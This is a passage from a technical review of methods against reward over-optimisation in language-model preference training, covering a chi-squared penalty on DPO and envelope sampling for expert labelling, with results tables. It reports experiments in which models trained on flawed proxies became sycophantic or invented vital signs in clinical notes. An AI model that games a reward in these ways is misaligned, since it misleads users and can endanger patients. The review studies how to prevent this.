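$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_w+\ln z_w) - \beta\,(z_l+\ln z_l)\big)\Big]$$

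The method adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and needs about as much compute as DPO. The added penalty has little effect on a response that has become rare, but it strongly discourages large increases in probability. If a very rare response has a reward 1 higher than the rest and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes it about 22,000 times as probable as before with the KL penalty alone, and about nine times as probable with both penalties.

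The theoretical benefit is that the data have to cover only a good policy, not every policy that training might produce. Let $\varepsilon$ be the squared error of the learned reward, averaged over the reference policy's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error on the trained policy's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,|\hat r - r^*|\,\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\varepsilon}$$

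The penalty charges the policy for the same quantity that makes this limit large. A policy can therefore raise its learned reward by exploiting errors only if the gain exceeds the charge. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$ and a suitable $\beta$, adding up the terms shows that the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2.4\,\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon}, \qquad C^* = 1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

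Here $C^*$ depends only on the policy we want to match. The corresponding limit for DPO contains the largest probability ratio of any policy. A KL penalty alone does not give this result, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, while the possible error grows with the ratio itself.

The earlier counterexample to DPO shows the difference. The trained policy gives 9.5% of its probability to a response whose reference probability is one in a million, a ratio of 95,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's implicit reward for this response is only about 1.1, so the response adds almost nothing to $\varepsilon$. With the extra term, the implicit reward is about 9,500. Even at a weight of one in a million, this would make $\varepsilon$ about 90, where the example allows 0.0001, so the policy could not count as having learned the reward accurately.

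The guarantee still assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on average over all the responses the reference policy might generate. A dataset of 92,000 comparisons would seldom include responses that the policy rarely generates, so in practice the network has to generalise correctly to them.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on summaries at $\beta=0.01$, this was the only earlier method that avoided over-optimisation. It also had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 6.9% compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.3% for importance weighting. On Anthropic's dialogues, however, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 67.2%, below DPO's 71.1%. For dialogues and general instructions, the researchers tried only $\beta = 0.05$, which may not suit a method with a stronger penalty.

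### Choosing which responses people label

None of these methods corrects a proxy that ranks the wrong responses higher. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask how to use a small number of expert labels to correct the proxy before the final optimisation.

The obvious choice is to label responses from the starting policy. If the proxy's worst mistakes concern responses that this policy rarely gives, the experts will hardly ever see them. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the repaired proxy, and $\rho$ the distribution of the labelled responses. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that optimising $r$ instead of $h$ lowers the KL-penalised true reward by at most

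$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\cdot\max_{y,\,t}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\rho(y)}\cdot\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r)$$

where $\pi_t$ runs through the optimal policies for every mixture of $r$ and $h$. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) The variance measures how much error the repair leaves on responses like the labelled ones. The ratio is large if the final policy might often give responses that were unlikely to receive a label.

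Because $h$ is not known in advance, they consider every reward within a chosen distance of the current proxy. For each response, they take the highest probability that the optimal policy for any of these rewards would give it, then rescale these probabilities to sum to one. They call this distribution the envelope and show that it minimises the worst-case ratio.

Sampling from the envelope starts with a policy $\pi_j$ optimised against the unrepaired proxy. The developer draws responses from $\pi_j$ and is more likely to accept those that it gives less often. The experts label the accepted responses, the developer repairs the proxy, and training starts again from the original policy, so the method needs an extra optimisation run. Long responses all have tiny probabilities, so they are accepted at nearly equal rates unless the allowed correction to the proxy is large. Envelope sampling can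 therefore come close to labelling the responses of $\pi_j$ without reweighting them. The researchers found that the reweighting was necessary when the proxy overrated several kinds of bad response to different degrees.

A test on sycophancy isolated the effect of which answers are labelled. A 27-billion-parameter model answered 58 general-knowledge questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising against a proxy that rewarded agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. After the proxy was repaired with 256 labels on the starting model's answers, optimising against it still gave an error rate above 33%. With 256 labels on envelope samples instead, the error rate was 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting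 model. The researchers calculated each optimal policy exactly, so training errors did not affect the results.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The proxy scored notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs. A stronger model rewrote the proxy's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the policy was then trained for 128 DPO updates.

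| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Proxy repaired with the starting policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Proxy repaired with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The 95% interval for the difference in quality between the two repairs was 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but quality barely rose above the untrained model's. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the "true" quality scores in place of physicians. The theory also assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the proxy, which a developer usually cannot check.

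Envelope labels are new human judgements on responses chosen because a policy may soon produce them more often, so Aouad and colleagues' limit on the useful KL budget doesn't apply.

### Higher frontier, higher peak or an earlier stop

A method that only stops the policy earlier ends at a point the original method already passed through. An experiment has to compare the two methods' checkpoints at the same KL to show that the new method has a higher frontier, and compare their best checkpoints at any KL to show that it has a higher peak. Few of these experiments make either comparison fully.

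| Method | KL reported | Reward at equal KL | Highest reward reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-online DPO | No | Unknown | Well above offline DPO, usually close to online |
| Stale samples with PPO | Perplexity instead | About the same as with fresh samples | Lower after the same number of updates |
| Several updates per batch | Perplexity instead | Lower | Higher for smaller policies with the same number of samples |
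| Repeated rounds of DPO | Yes | Higher than offline DPO | Probably higher |
| HyPO | Yes, for summaries | Unclear | Above DPO's final policy, below PPO |
| Importance weighting | Yes, except on general chat benchmarks | Probably higher than offline DPO | Higher in most tests |
| Chi-squared penalty | Yes, for summaries and dialogues | Unclear | Depends on the benchmark |
| Envelope sampling | No | Unknown | Higher when the proxy overrates rare responses |

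Repeated rounds of DPO give the clearest evidence of a higher frontier, because the researchers plotted whole reward-KL curves. Semi-online training gives the clearest evidence of a higher peak than offline DPO, and on chat tasks the methods differed only in how often the copy of the model used for sampling was updated. Asynchronous training mainly reaches the same point sooner.

The effects of the corrected offline losses are harder to separate from those of early stopping, which also accounted for most of the KL penalty's effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Importance weighting stops the policy early at a small $\beta$, but its higher win rate at $\beta=0.1$ suggests some real improvement. HyPO and the chi-squared penalty clearly limit drift, and comparing them with DPO checkpoints at the same KL would show whether they do more. Stopping early is still useful when it requires no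 evaluation during training.
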